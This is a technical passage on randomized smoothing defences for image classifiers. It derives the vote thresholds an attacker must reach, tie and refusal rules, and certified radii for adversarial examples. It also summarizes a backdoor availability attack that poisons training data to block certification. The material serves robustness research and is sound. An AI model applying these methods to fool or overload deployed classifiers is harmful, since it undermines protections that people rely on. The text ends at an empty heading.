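An adversarial example of level t exists for x_o within r exactly when t is at most M. If M is 0.84, for instance, one exists for 84% of the levels between 0 and 1. The average over all levels is therefore M, counting 1 where an example exists and 0 where none does.

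Now take the average over many inputs as well. Let S(t) be the share of inputs that have an adversarial example of level t within r. Since the order of the two averages doesn't matter,

average of M over inputs = ∫₀¹ S(t) dt.

The left side is the expected worst-case error. The right side is the share of inputs that an attacker can bring to level t, averaged over all levels. The expected worst-case error is therefore the area under the graph of S(t) against t.

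The equality needs some conditions:

- Both sides must use the same reference label. Expected error normally uses the true label, while the level-P_a definition uses the ideal classifier's label for the original. The two agree if the test includes only originals that the ideal classifier labels correctly.
- Both sides must use the same distance limit and the strongest change within it. If an actual attack finds weaker changes, the equality holds for the images that it found, but both sides may be too low.
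- The averages must be mathematically well defined. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, this is the case for neural networks with continuous activation functions.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a version of this equality for two labels. They state it for classifiers whose probabilities vary continuously with the input, as they do under Gaussian smoothing, or take only finitely many values. Continuity guarantees that some altered input reaches M. Without it, an adversarial example might not exist at the single level t = M, but one level does not affect an average over all levels. The equality for levels also holds with any number of labels, because it only distinguishes the reference label from the rest.

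Their version implies that for any random classifier with two labels, some fixed rule does at least as well. Each rule returns "hawk" whenever the random classifier's probability of returning "hawk" exceeds some threshold. The random classifier's expected worst-case error equals the average error of these rules over all thresholds, so at least one rule's error is no higher. For a classifier that returns a single noisy vote, the rules are versions of the ideal smoothed classifier, though the best threshold need not be one half.

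This does not contradict the 2020 proof by Pinot and colleagues that randomness can always improve on a deterministic classifier, because that proof concerns an attacker who is penalized for making changes. The argument from thresholds also fails with more than two labels, and *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* constructs cases in which randomness considerably reduces the lowest achievable error.

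The equality also implies that the expected error only loosely bounds S(t) at a particular level t. If the expected error is E, then S(t) is at most E/t and at least (E − t)/(1 − t). With an expected error of 0.4, the share of inputs with an adversarial example of level 0.8 can be anything from zero to one half. The expected error must reach 0.9 to guarantee that at least half of the inputs have one.

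### Two classifiers under every definition

Suppose two smoothed classifiers, A and B, choose between "owl" and "hawk" by a majority of 101 votes with σ = 0.25. A tester tests both on the same five owl photographs and finds the strongest change within the distance limit. The ideal version of each classifier labels all five originals correctly.

| Classifier and photographs | Wrong answer, original | Wrong answer, altered | Wrong-vote probability q, altered |
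|---|---|---|---|
| A, photographs 1 to 3 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| A, photographs 4 and 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| B, all five photographs | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.515 |

An attack on A is reliable on three photographs and useless on the other two, while an attack on B has a moderate chance of success on every photograph. The next table applies each definition to these figures. The results for the attacker-side definition are for an attacker who adds noise with σ = 0.25 to the altered photograph and submits the result to the base classifier.

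| Definition | Classifier A | Classifier B | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with an adversarial example of level 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | B |
| Photographs with an adversarial example of level 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A |
| Security game, average points | 2.5 of 5 | 3.1 of 5 | B |
| Expected worst-case error | 0.50 | 0.62 | B |
| Photographs whose answers shift by more than 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A |
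| Average certified strength of attacks past the boundary | 0.031 | 0.009 | A |
| Photographs with attacker-side success of at least 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A |

Averaging S(t) over all levels gives each classifier's average error. For A, the share S(t) is 0.6 up to level 0.84 and zero above it, so the average error is 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0.50. For B, S(t) is 1 up to level 0.62 and zero above it, so the average error is 0.62. B is more vulnerable at every level up to 0.62, and A is more vulnerable between 0.62 and 0.84. Above 0.84, neither classifier has any adversarial examples.

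Another reason the shift in the answers favours B is that B is already wrong on 16% of runs without an attack, so the attack adds only 0.46, compared with 0.84 on the three photographs that are vulnerable under A. Expected error includes that 16% because it counts wrong answers whatever their cause.

A single round of the security game could easily mislead the tester. The attacker scores more points against A than against B in about one round in five, even though the average is higher against B. The scores are equal in another 28% of rounds. The attacker never scores more than three points against A, but scores four or five against B in 37% of rounds.

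The required probability matters as much in the attacker-side definition as it does for confidence levels. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.5 would make B the more vulnerable classifier, with five vulnerable photographs compared with three for the other classifier. At 0.8, neither classifier would have any vulnerable photographs.

### A threshold or an average

The best argument for an average is that it predicts total damage. If a photo-sharing service screens a million altered images and each gets one attempt, the expected number that pass is a million times the average error. The share of images that reach level 0.8 doesn't determine this number. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues choose the average for much the same reason, since they care about a classifier's long-term performance rather than an attacker who retries the same input.

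An average also avoids an arbitrary cut-off. At level 0.8, an image that works 81% of the time counts as a success, but one that works 79% of the time counts as a failure. No one has shown that attackers need 0.8 rather than 0.7, and the comparison of A and B shows that the choice of level can reverse a ranking.

A threshold is more useful when a particular input matters. Someone who has one chance to get one photograph past a filter gains little from knowing that attacks succeed half the time on average, because they could have even odds on every photograph, or always succeed on half of them and never on the rest. A threshold also suits a defender who wants to promise that no small change to a given image will make the classifier wrong more than, say, 1% of the time. Like an ordinary certificate, this promise applies to a single original image, so an average over many images can't provide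 it.

Dimitrov and colleagues found an example in which a high average success rate hid regions where most attacks failed. They examined 24 sets of altered digits, each made by rotating, scaling and shearing an image by varying amounts. On average, 95.5% of the images in a set fooled the network. They then looked at the small part of each set closest to the original image. In 14 of the 24 sets, fewer than half of the images in this part fooled the network, and in nine sets none did. This average is over transformations, not the classifier's noise, but the problem is the same. An attacker who relied on the 95.5% and preferred the smallest changes would often have picked images that did not fool the network.

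Testers who estimate a probability for each altered image don't have to choose between the two measures. The share of images above each level gives the whole curve S(t), and the area under the curve gives the average. With 200 runs per image, as in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.035, which is precise enough to distinguish the photographs that fool A 84% of the time from those that fool B 62% of the time.

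## How often single votes must be wrong to reach the level

For a majority vote between two labels, whether an altered input reaches level P_a depends only on the number of votes n and the probability q that a single vote is wrong. The required value q* is the smallest q that makes the majority wrong with probability P_a. At P_a = 0.8, q* is about 0.54 with 101 votes and barely above 0.5 with 100,001.

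### From single votes to a majority

Suppose that n is odd and that there are two labels, so a tie is impossible. Each vote at the altered input is wrong with probability q. The system draws separate noise for every copy, so the votes are independent. Let W be the number of wrong votes. The chance that j particular votes are wrong and the other n − j are right is q^j (1 − q)^(n−j), and there are C(n, j) ways to choose which j votes are wrong. Therefore

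P[W = j] = C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n−j).

This is the binomial distribution with parameters n and q. The Marquis de Condorcet used the same calculation in 1785 to study majority decisions by juries. He assumed that voters decide independently, which is doubtful for people but true by design for a classifier that draws fresh noise for each vote.

The deployed classifier returns the wrong label if at least m = (n + 1)/2 votes are wrong. The probability of label change is therefore the upper tail of the binomial distribution, the sum of P[W = j] for j from m to n. With 101 votes this sum has 51 terms, and finding q* means solving an equation of degree 101.

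A single integral can replace the sum. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each vote, and the vote is wrong if its number is below q. At least m votes are wrong exactly when the m-th smallest number is below q. For the m-th smallest number to be close to t, m − 1 of the others must lie below t and n − m above it. Its probability density at t is therefore proportional to t^(m−1) (1 − t)^(n−m). The tail probability is the area under this curve from 0 to q, divided by the area from 0 to 1.

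Mathematicians have names for these areas:

- The beta function B(a, b) is the integral of t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to 1.
- The incomplete beta function B_q(a, b) is the same integral from 0 to q.
- The regularized incomplete beta function I_q(a, b) is the ratio B_q(a, b)/B(a, b), which lies between 0 and 1.

In this notation,

P[W ≥ m] = I_q(m, n − m + 1).

NIST's reference page *Incomplete Beta Functions* lists this identity for all whole numbers m and n with m between 1 and n. When n is odd and m is (n + 1)/2, both parameters equal (n + 1)/2.

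If q rises while the random numbers stay the same, right votes can become wrong but wrong votes cannot become right. I_q therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1 as q does, and each level between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one value of q. The inverse function, written I⁻¹, finds that value:

q* = I⁻¹ at P_a, with both parameters equal to (n + 1)/2.

The altered input is an adversarial example of level P_a if and only if q is at least q*. Standard statistical software computes the inverse directly.

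### From one vote to 100,001

With n = 1, the classifier's answer is the single vote, so the label changes with probability q, and q* = P_a. The formula gives the same result because both parameters are 1 and the curve is flat.

With n = 3, the majority is wrong if two or three votes are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q), and all three with probability q³. The sum is 3q² − 2q³. The integral gives the same result: both parameters are 2, the area under t(1 − t) from 0 to q is q²/2 − q³/3, and the whole area is 1/6. For level 0.8, the condition is

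3q² − 2q³ = 0.8.

Trying q = 0.7 gives 0.784, which is too low, and q = 0.72 gives 0.809, which is too high. The solution is about 0.713.

The table shows q* for larger samples and higher levels.

| Votes n | Level 0.8 | Level 0.95 | Level 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.865 | 0.982 |
| 101 | 0.542 | 0.581 | 0.650 |
| 100,001 | 0.5013 | 0.5026 | 0.5049 |

With 101 votes, an attacker at level 0.8 needs only about 55 wrong votes on average, four more than the smallest majority. In their experiments, Maho and colleagues use a test that requires a share P_a of single votes to be wrong. This share agrees with q* only in the first row.

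As n grows, reaching a higher level also requires a smaller increase in the share of wrong votes. Going from level 0.8 to 0.999 raises the required share by about 20 percentage points if the classifier takes one vote, 11 points if it takes 101, and less than half a point if it takes 100,001. An attack that gets clearly past the boundary of a classifier that takes a very large number of votes therefore reaches almost every level.

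### An approximation for many votes

When n is large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution with the same mean, nq, and the same standard deviation, √(nq(1 − q)). A wrong majority means that W exceeds n/2. For odd n, n/2 lies halfway between the largest losing count and the smallest winning one, which is where the normal approximation works best. The probability of label change is then approximately

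Φ( √n (q − ½) / √(q(1 − q)) ).

Let z be Φ⁻¹(P_a), which is 0.84 for level 0.8, 1.64 for level 0.95 and 3.09 for level 0.999. Setting the probability equal to P_a gives

√n (q − ½) = z √(q(1 − q)).

With many votes, q* is close to one half, so √(q(1 − q)) is also close to one half. Substituting this value gives

q* ≈ ½ + z/(2√n).

For 101 votes and level 0.8, the approximation gives 0.5419, and the exact value is 0.5417. At level 0.999, it gives 0.654 instead of 0.650. The approximation fails for very small samples. With three votes and level 0.999, it gives 1.39, which is not a probability. Solving the equation without the last substitution replaces √n with √(n + z²). This keeps the result below 1, but with three votes and level 0.999 it is too low, at 0.94 instead of 0.98.

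The required lead over one half shrinks with the square root of n, so the defender has to take four times as many votes to halve it. The same formula shows how many votes it takes before a given q is enough for the attacker:

n ≈ (z/(2q − 1))².

The attacked owl photograph in the example has q = 0.55. At this value, an input reaches level 0.8 with about 71 votes, level 0.95 with about 270, and level 0.999 with about 950.

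### Even numbers of votes

Maho and colleagues state the condition for any n and set both beta parameters to 1 + ⌊n/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For odd n this equals (n + 1)/2, so their formula is exact. For even n, the votes can tie, and the correct parameters depend on how the system breaks ties.

The attacker needs at least n/2 + 1 wrong votes if the original label wins ties, and at least n/2 if the wrong label does. Substituting these two values for m in the tail formula gives the parameters in the table. If a coin toss breaks ties, the probability is the average of those for the two cases, which simplifies to I_q(n/2, n/2) by an identity on NIST's page.

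| Rule for ties | Beta parameters | q* at level 0.8, n = 2 | q* at level 0.8, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label wins | n/2 + 1 and n/2 | 0.894 | 0.547 |
| Coin toss | n/2 and n/2 | 0.800 | 0.542 |
| Wrong label wins | n/2 and n/2 + 1 | 0.553 | 0.537 |
| Published formula | n/2 + 1 and n/2 + 1 | 0.713 | 0.542 |

For even n, the published formula is the exact condition for n + 1 votes and matches none of the three rules. Maho and colleagues state in the text that the number of wrong votes must be greater than n/2, so the original label wins ties and the second parameter should be n/2. Under this rule, with 100 votes, an input that just meets the published condition changes the label with probability 0.77, not 0.80. If the wrong label wins ties, the probability is 0.83. The error matters for small even n but shrinks toward zero as n grows.

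The coin-toss parameters are the same as those for n − 1 votes, so a classifier that takes 100 votes and tosses a coin when they tie is exactly as vulnerable as one that takes 99.

Papers on language models use various tie rules for a similar procedure called self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the correct answer a 50% chance in a two-way tie, while *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) allows any chance between 0 and 1. If v is the chance that a tie goes to the wrong label, the probability of label change is

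(1 − v) I_q(n/2 + 1, n/2) + v I_q(n/2, n/2 + 1).

Another common rule breaks ties by picking the label that comes first in the list of classes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this rule and reports ties in 7.5% of runs on a mathematics competition and 0.8% on a science test with four options per question. Random tie-breaking changed its main measure by at most 0.009. For an attacked image classifier, the rule makes q* depend on the direction of the attack. If "owl" comes before "hawk" in the list, "owl" wins every tie. With 100 votes and level 0.8, turning an owl into a hawk requires q = 0.547, while the reverse requires 0.537.

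### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the deployed classifier returns the label with the most votes. The original label can therefore win even when most votes are wrong, if the wrong votes are split among several labels. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives the example of an answer that wins with 20% of the votes because all the other answers differ from one another.

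Suppose 40% of votes at an altered image go to "owl", the original label, so q is 0.60. The table shows the probability that the label changes with 101 votes, for three ways of dividing the wrong votes among the other labels.

| Division of the wrong votes | Probability of label change |
|---|---|
| "Hawk" gets 60% | 0.98 |
| "Hawk" and "eagle" get 30% each | about 0.18 |
| Ten labels get 6% each | practically 0 |

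With more than two labels, the two-class condition, q ≥ q*, is still necessary for an attack to reach level P_a, but it may not be sufficient. The label can change only if at least half of the votes are wrong, because no other label can beat one that has more than half. Splitting the wrong votes among several labels can only make a change less likely. A defender who knows that q is below q* can therefore rule out level P_a for any number of labels.

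*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves a more general version, in which up to ℓ labels count as correct. The vote can go wrong only if at least 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes are wrong. This share is one half when only one label is correct. It falls to one third if both "owl" and "barn owl" are acceptable, because correct votes can split between the two labels. The paper also shows that the error of the vote is at most ℓ + 1 times the average error of the voters. With one correct label, level 0.8 therefore requires q to be at least 0.4. This bound is weaker than the 0.542 for 101 independent votes, but it doesn't assume independence, so it also covers a system that reuses noise within a query.

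An attacker can be sure of success if a single wrong label gets each vote with probability q* or more. That label then has a majority with probability at least P_a, however the remaining votes fall. This condition is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be, since the label only has to beat "owl". If p_h and p_o are the probabilities that a vote goes to "hawk" and "owl", and p_h is larger, a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* implies that

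P[label change] ≥ 1 − exp(−n (√p_h − √p_o)²).

For example, if each vote has a 33% chance of being "hawk" and a 20% chance of being "owl", 101 votes are guaranteed to reach level 0.8, however the remaining 47% is split among the other classes. The bound is cautious, since "hawk" actually gets more votes than "owl" on about 96% of runs.

In a targeted attack, the target label must also beat every other label. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if the most likely of k labels leads each of the others by at least γ, it wins a vote of n samples with probability at least 1 − (k − 1) exp(−nγ²/2). To reach level 0.8 with 1,000 labels, a lead of 0.42 is enough with 101 votes and a lead of 0.042 is enough with 10,001. These leads are often much larger than necessary, because the proof adds up the chances of losing to each rival separately.

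With a very large number of votes, the label changes almost surely if any wrong label is more likely than the original. The required q ranges from one half, when all wrong votes go to one label, to (k − 1)/k, when they split evenly among the other labels. It is never higher, because some other label must be ahead once the original label's share falls below 1/k. With 1,000 labels, an attacker might therefore need 99.9% of votes to be wrong.

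No exact condition can be stated in terms of q alone. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show something similar for language models: knowing which single answers are correct generally does not determine the accuracy of the vote, because the wrong answers may or may not agree with each other. They derive the best possible upper and lower limits on that accuracy. In their tests on a large set of stored answers, the distance between the limits fell by more than half when they also recorded refusals and the available options.

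The probability of label change can be calculated exactly if the probability of every label is known. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* calls this intractable for large n because the votes can be split among the labels in so many ways. For example, 101 votes can be split among three labels in 5,253 ways, and among ten labels in about 4.6 trillion. A program can avoid listing every split by fixing the number of votes for the original label and adding the other labels one at a time, which makes the calculation easy for a hundred votes.

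The two-class condition may nevertheless be a good approximation for many images. Cohen and colleagues observed that votes not cast for the leading label usually go to one runner-up rather than spreading evenly over the other classes. The approximation still reduces the certified radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) obtained an average radius of 0.61 when it estimated the runner-up separately, compared with 0.50 when it merged all the other labels. Both findings are for original images, and an attacked image close to a point where several classes meet could have a very different split of votes.

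### When the classifier can refuse to answer

The prediction rule of Cohen and colleagues returns the leading label only if it is well ahead of the runner-up. The rule calculates the probability that two equally likely labels would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, and returns no label if this probability is above α. With two labels, 100 votes and α = 0.001, a label needs at least 67 votes, because the probability is 0.0018 for a split of 66 to 34 and 0.0009 for a split of 67 to 33.

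To force a wrong label at level 0.8, the attacker needs at least 67 wrong votes with probability 0.8. The condition is I_q(67, 34) = 0.8, which gives q of about 0.70. To prevent the original label from being the answer, the attacker needs only 34 wrong votes, because that keeps the label below 67 votes. The condition is I_q(34, 67) = 0.8, which gives q of about 0.38. The table compares these goals at level 0.8 with α = 0.001. A coin toss breaks ties in the plain majority vote.

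| Votes n | Votes needed for an answer | q for a wrong label, no refusals allowed | q for a wrong label, refusals allowed | q for a wrong label or a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.542 | 0.703 | 0.376 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 0.513 | 0.566 | 0.461 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 0.504 | 0.521 | 0.488 |

Letting the classifier refuse makes it harder to force a wrong label but easier to prevent a right one. With 100 votes, it refuses on at least 80% of runs when q is between 0.376 and 0.624, and on 99.9% at q = 0.5. When q is between 0.624 and 0.703, it almost never returns the original label, but neither refusals nor wrong labels alone reach level 0.8. More votes bring all the thresholds closer to one half, so both effects shrink.

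As long as q is below one half, the rule almost never returns the wrong label. With two labels and 100 votes, the chance is at most 0.0004. Refusals can occur well before q reaches one half. To address them, Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter certificate that would guarantee that the original label stays ahead by some margin. With 100 votes, the original label needs about 77% of the votes to keep refusals below 1%.

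The figure of 67 votes applies only to two labels. With more, the rule compares the two leading counts and ignores the rest. If other labels take 40 of the 100 votes, the leader needs 44 of the remaining 60. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that this comparison is valid for any number of labels, even though the votes determine which two labels are compared. They illustrate it with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which the leader had 276 votes and the runner-up 214. If the two candidates were equally popular, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.006. That is significant at the usual 5% threshold, but a smoothed classifier with α = 0.001 would abstain.

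A tester who makes the classifier always return a label doesn't have to decide whether refusals count as successes. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to defend against attacks that extract private information, does this when testing those attacks. Otherwise, an attack might fail only because the classifier returned no label, which would make the defence look better than it is.

An attacker may also want the classifier to refuse. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, study systems that pass an input to a fallback, such as a human operator, when they can't certify the answer. An attacker who triggers the fallback often enough can overload it. In their experiments, corrupting 1% of the training data let a hidden trigger in the input prevent certification, which reduced certified robustness by up to 95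 percentage points. They tested certificates other than smoothing, but a smoothed classifier that refuses close votes has the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it without access to the training data.

Some systems often refuse to answer even without an attack. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smooths language models used to detect malicious network traffic. Each vote requires running the model, so certification uses only 200 votes, and with α = 0.001 a label needs 123 of them. When the noise affected every feature of the traffic, up to 68% of inputs got no answer. On the same dataset, limiting the noise to features that an attacker controls reduced this to 8%. At a refusal rate of 68%, counting refusals as label changes would classify many unaltered inputs as adversarial examples.

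## How the certified radius grows with the required level

An ordinary certificate gives a distance within which the ideal smoothed classifier keeps its label. An attacker who wants the deployed classifier to return a wrong label with probability 0.8 has to move the input further, because each vote must be wrong with a probability q* slightly above one half. This adds at least σ Φ⁻¹(q*) to the distance, which is about a tenth of σ with 101 votes.

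### The worst base classifier

Suppose there are two labels, and each vote at the original photograph is "owl" with probability p_A. An attacker then moves the photograph a distance r in some direction. The certificate depends on how far the probability of an "owl" vote can fall if all we know about the base classifier is p_A.

The noisy copies of the original form a round cloud, and the noisy copies of the altered photograph form an identical cloud a distance r away. Take any point in the input space and let s be its position along the direction of the attack, measured from the original. The density of the altered cloud at this point, divided by the density of the original cloud, is

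exp((2rs − r²)/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on s because the clouds differ only along the attack direction. It rises with s, so the move makes points further along that direction more likely and points further back less likely.

The base classifier labels some region of the input space "owl", and this region contains a share p_A of the original cloud. The label loses the most votes if the region consists of the points with the lowest ratio, which are all the points where s is at most some value t. This region is a half-space, meaning that it is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

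No region with the same share of the original cloud keeps fewer "owl" votes under the altered cloud than the half-space does. Let H be the half-space and let A be another "owl" region with the same share, p_A. A leaves out part of H and includes some points outside H instead. These two parts have equal probability under the original cloud, since both regions add up to p_A. But every added point has a higher ratio than any point left out, so the added part has more probability under the altered cloud, and A keeps at least as many "owl" votes as H.

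This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. They used it to find the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Cohen and colleagues treat the base classifier as such a test, with the two clouds as the distributions.

The rest is a short calculation. Under the original cloud, s has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so H contains a share p_A if it ends at t = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). This is the certified radius R. The attack shifts the mean of s to r, so the probability of an "owl" vote in the worst case is

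Φ((R − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, R is about 0.32. On average, "owl" keeps at least 68% of the votes after a change of length 0.2 and at least 53% after a change of length 0.3. This minimum falls to one half at length R, so the ideal classifier keeps its label for every shorter change.

The value of p_A alone isn't enough to certify a larger radius, because a classifier with H as its "owl" region loses the label just beyond R. However, the flat boundary of H is perpendicular to the direction of the attack, so an attack in another direction has a different worst-case classifier, and no single network can be the worst case in every direction.

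*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shortens the proof by averaging the classifier's outputs over the noise in every direction except that of the attack. This leaves a function of one variable whose output lies between 0 and 1. The worst such function is 1 up to R and 0 beyond it.

### A limit on how fast the votes can change

Let p(x) be the probability that one vote at x gives "owl". The calculation above shows that Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most r/σ when the input moves a distance r. If the two inputs swap roles, the same argument shows that it can rise by at most r/σ. For any inputs x and x′ that are a distance r apart,

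|Φ⁻¹(p(x′)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ r/σ.

The certificate follows from this slope bound. At the original input, Φ⁻¹(p) is R/σ. At any point where "owl" loses its majority, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero or less. It can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the attacker has to move the input by at least R.

Two groups proved the slope bound independently in 2019. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) derived it in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* from the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues. They wanted to certify saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a network's decision, so their version covers any function with values between 0 and 1. A vote is the special case in which the function is always 0 or 1.

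Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, instead looked at how steeply p can change at a single point. Among all base classifiers with the same p, a half-space again gives the steepest change, at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve. This rate is about 0.40/σ at p = 0.5 but only 0.027/σ at p = 0.99, about fifteen times smaller. The steepest rate of change for Φ⁻¹(p) is the rate for p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which is 1/σ at every p.

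Salman and colleagues also prove that p never changes faster than about 0.80/σ. Applying this one rate at every p gives a simpler bound, but it certifies a much smaller radius, at most 0.63σ even if every vote agrees and R is infinite.

A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Brau and colleagues point out that no classifier with more than one label is Lipschitz, because its output jumps between labels at the boundary. Averaging over the noise smooths out these jumps, so the slope bound on the vote probability holds for any network.

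The slope bound also gives the multi-class radius. When the input moves a distance r, Φ⁻¹ of the leading label's probability falls by at most r/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's probability rises by at most r/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, so the leading label stays ahead as long as r is less than σ/2 times the original gap.

### Two derivations of the level-P_a radius

With two labels and an odd number of votes, an altered input x_a is an adversarial example of level P_a exactly when q, the probability that one vote at x_a is wrong, is at least q*. The level-P_a radius is

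R + σ Φ⁻¹(q*).

No adversarial example of level P_a can exist at any shorter distance from the original.

Maho and colleagues derive this by certifying both inputs. The certificate around the original x_o is a ball of radius R in which the ideal classifier returns "owl". If P_a is above one half, q* is too, so the ideal classifier returns "hawk" at x_a. The altered photograph then has its own certificate, a ball of radius σ Φ⁻¹(q) in which the label stays "hawk". This radius is at least σ Φ⁻¹(q*).

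The two balls can't overlap, since a point inside both would have two labels. The distance between their centres is therefore at least the sum of their radii. Maho and colleagues reach the same bound using a straight line from x_o to x_a. The line crosses the boundary of g_σ at some point x_b, and each certificate sets a minimum length for the part of the line on its side of x_b.

This argument applies only when the level is above one half. At one half, the second ball shrinks to a point and the sum is just R. Below one half, an altered input can reach the level while the ideal classifier still labels it "owl", so there is no "hawk" ball around x_a, and the line from x_o to x_a may not cross the boundary.

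The slope bound gives the same formula without using the boundary. To reach the level, the attacker must reduce the probability of an "owl" vote from p_A to 1 − q* or less. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, this is a drop from Φ⁻¹(p_A) to −Φ⁻¹(q*), because Φ⁻¹(1 − q*) = −Φ⁻¹(q*). A drop of that size takes a distance of at least

σ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) + Φ⁻¹(q*)) = R + σ Φ⁻¹(q*).

No step requires q* to exceed one half, so the formula holds at every level between 0 and 1. At levels below one half, Φ⁻¹(q*) is negative and the radius is smaller than R.

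The formula also remains valid with more than two labels, because q still has to reach q*. The attacker may need a larger perturbation in that case.

### A flat boundary attains the bound

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the base classifier is linear, the certified radius is exactly the distance from the input to the classifier's flat boundary. Suppose the attacker moves the photograph straight across this boundary to a distance d past it. Each vote there is wrong with probability Φ(d/σ), which equals q* when d is σ Φ⁻¹(q*). At that point, the attacker has moved the photograph a total distance of R + σ Φ⁻¹(q*) and reached level P_a exactly.

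The linear classifier loses "owl" votes as fast as the slope bound allows along the whole path, so no formula that uses only p_A, σ, n and P_a can give a larger radius that is always safe. This holds for every number of votes and at every level.

### How much distance a level adds

The added distance σ Φ⁻¹(q*) depends on the noise, the number of votes and the required level, but not on the photograph or the network. The table lists this distance for two levels, and the resulting radius in the example with σ = 0.25 and R = 0.32.

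| Votes n | Added distance, level 0.8 | Radius, level 0.8 | Added distance, level 0.999 | Radius, level 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84σ | 0.531 | 3.09σ | 1.093 |
| 3 | 0.56σ | 0.461 | 2.09σ | 0.843 |
| 101 | 0.105σ | 0.347 | 0.385σ | 0.417 |
| 100,001 | 0.003σ | 0.321 | 0.012σ | 0.323 |

The attacker in the earlier example moved the owl photograph by 0.35, which is just outside the level-0.8 radius for 101 votes. The deployed classifier then returned "hawk" on 84% of runs. With three votes, the level-0.8 radius is 0.461, so the same change is well inside it, and the label changes on only about 57% of runs.

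For a large n, there is a simple approximation. The required wrong-vote probability is about ½ + z/(2√n), where z is Φ⁻¹(P_a). Near zero, Φ rises at a rate of 1/√(2π), so Φ⁻¹ turns a small lead over one half into √(2π) times that lead. Multiplying by σ gives

added distance ≈ √(π/2) · zσ/√n ≈ 1.25 zσ/√n.

At level 0.8, this approximation agrees with the exact value to three decimal places for 101 votes. With three votes it gives 0.61σ instead of 0.56σ, and with one vote it gives 1.05σ instead of 0.84σ.

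The factor 1.25 comes from the standard deviation of a median. Suppose the altered photograph is a distance d past a flat boundary. The noisy copies' distances past the boundary are normally distributed around d with standard deviation σ. The majority is wrong exactly when the median copy is on the wrong side. The median of n such distances has a standard deviation of about 1.25σ/√n, and the attacker has to move the photograph z of these standard deviations past the boundary.

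The added distance is small and shrinks slowly as the number of votes grows. In the example, level 0.8 adds about 8% to the certified radius with 101 votes and less than 1% with about 6,800 or more. The ordinary certificate is therefore a good approximation of the level-0.8 radius for most deployed classifiers, but not for those that take only a few votes.

The derivation is the same for an even number of votes, but q* depends on the rule for ties. With 100 votes and level 0.8, the radius in the example is only 0.003 larger if the original label wins ties than if q* comes from the published formula.

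Better training also leaves the added distance unchanged. Salman and colleagues trained base classifiers on attacked images with added noise, which raised the share of ImageNet images correctly classified and certified at distance 0.5 from 49% to 56%. This training increases p_A and therefore R, but the term for the level depends only on σ, n and P_a.

### Distances in real attacks

Real networks are usually far from the worst case. In experiments by Maho and colleagues, attacks needed changes at least 30 times as long as the certified radius. This ratio overstates how much larger the true safe distance is, because the attacks used only the classifier's labels and stopped after at most 2,000 queries. A stronger attack might have found closer examples.

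Compared with such distances, a high required level adds little to how far the attacker must move. Maho and colleagues report that attackers had to move only slightly further, even though their stricter test required a share P_a of single votes to be wrong. At P_a = 0.8, the added distance is roughly 0.84σ, even for large samples, or 0.21 at the largest σ in their experiments, 0.25.

They also found that attackers needed larger changes against classifiers with fewer votes. They attribute this to the answers near the boundary, which are so random when there are few votes that they mislead the attacker's search. This is more plausible than an explanation based on the level-P_a radius. That radius also grows as n falls, but it doesn't explain the result, because their test demanded the same share of wrong votes at every n.

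Delattre and colleagues, in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, attribute part of the gap to the networks' own smoothness. They prove a tighter slope bound for base classifiers whose scores change at a limited rate, which increases both the certified radius and the added distance. They estimate the local rate at 235 per unit of distance for a standard network trained without noise, and 3.8 for the same design trained with noise at σ = 1.0.

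These estimates come from a search for the steepest change near an image. They are not proven limits, so they can't be used in a certificate. The theorem also applies to classifiers that average the network's scores. In a majority vote, each vote jumps from one label to another, so its rate of change has no limit, and 1/σ remains the best general slope.

### Adding the option to refuse

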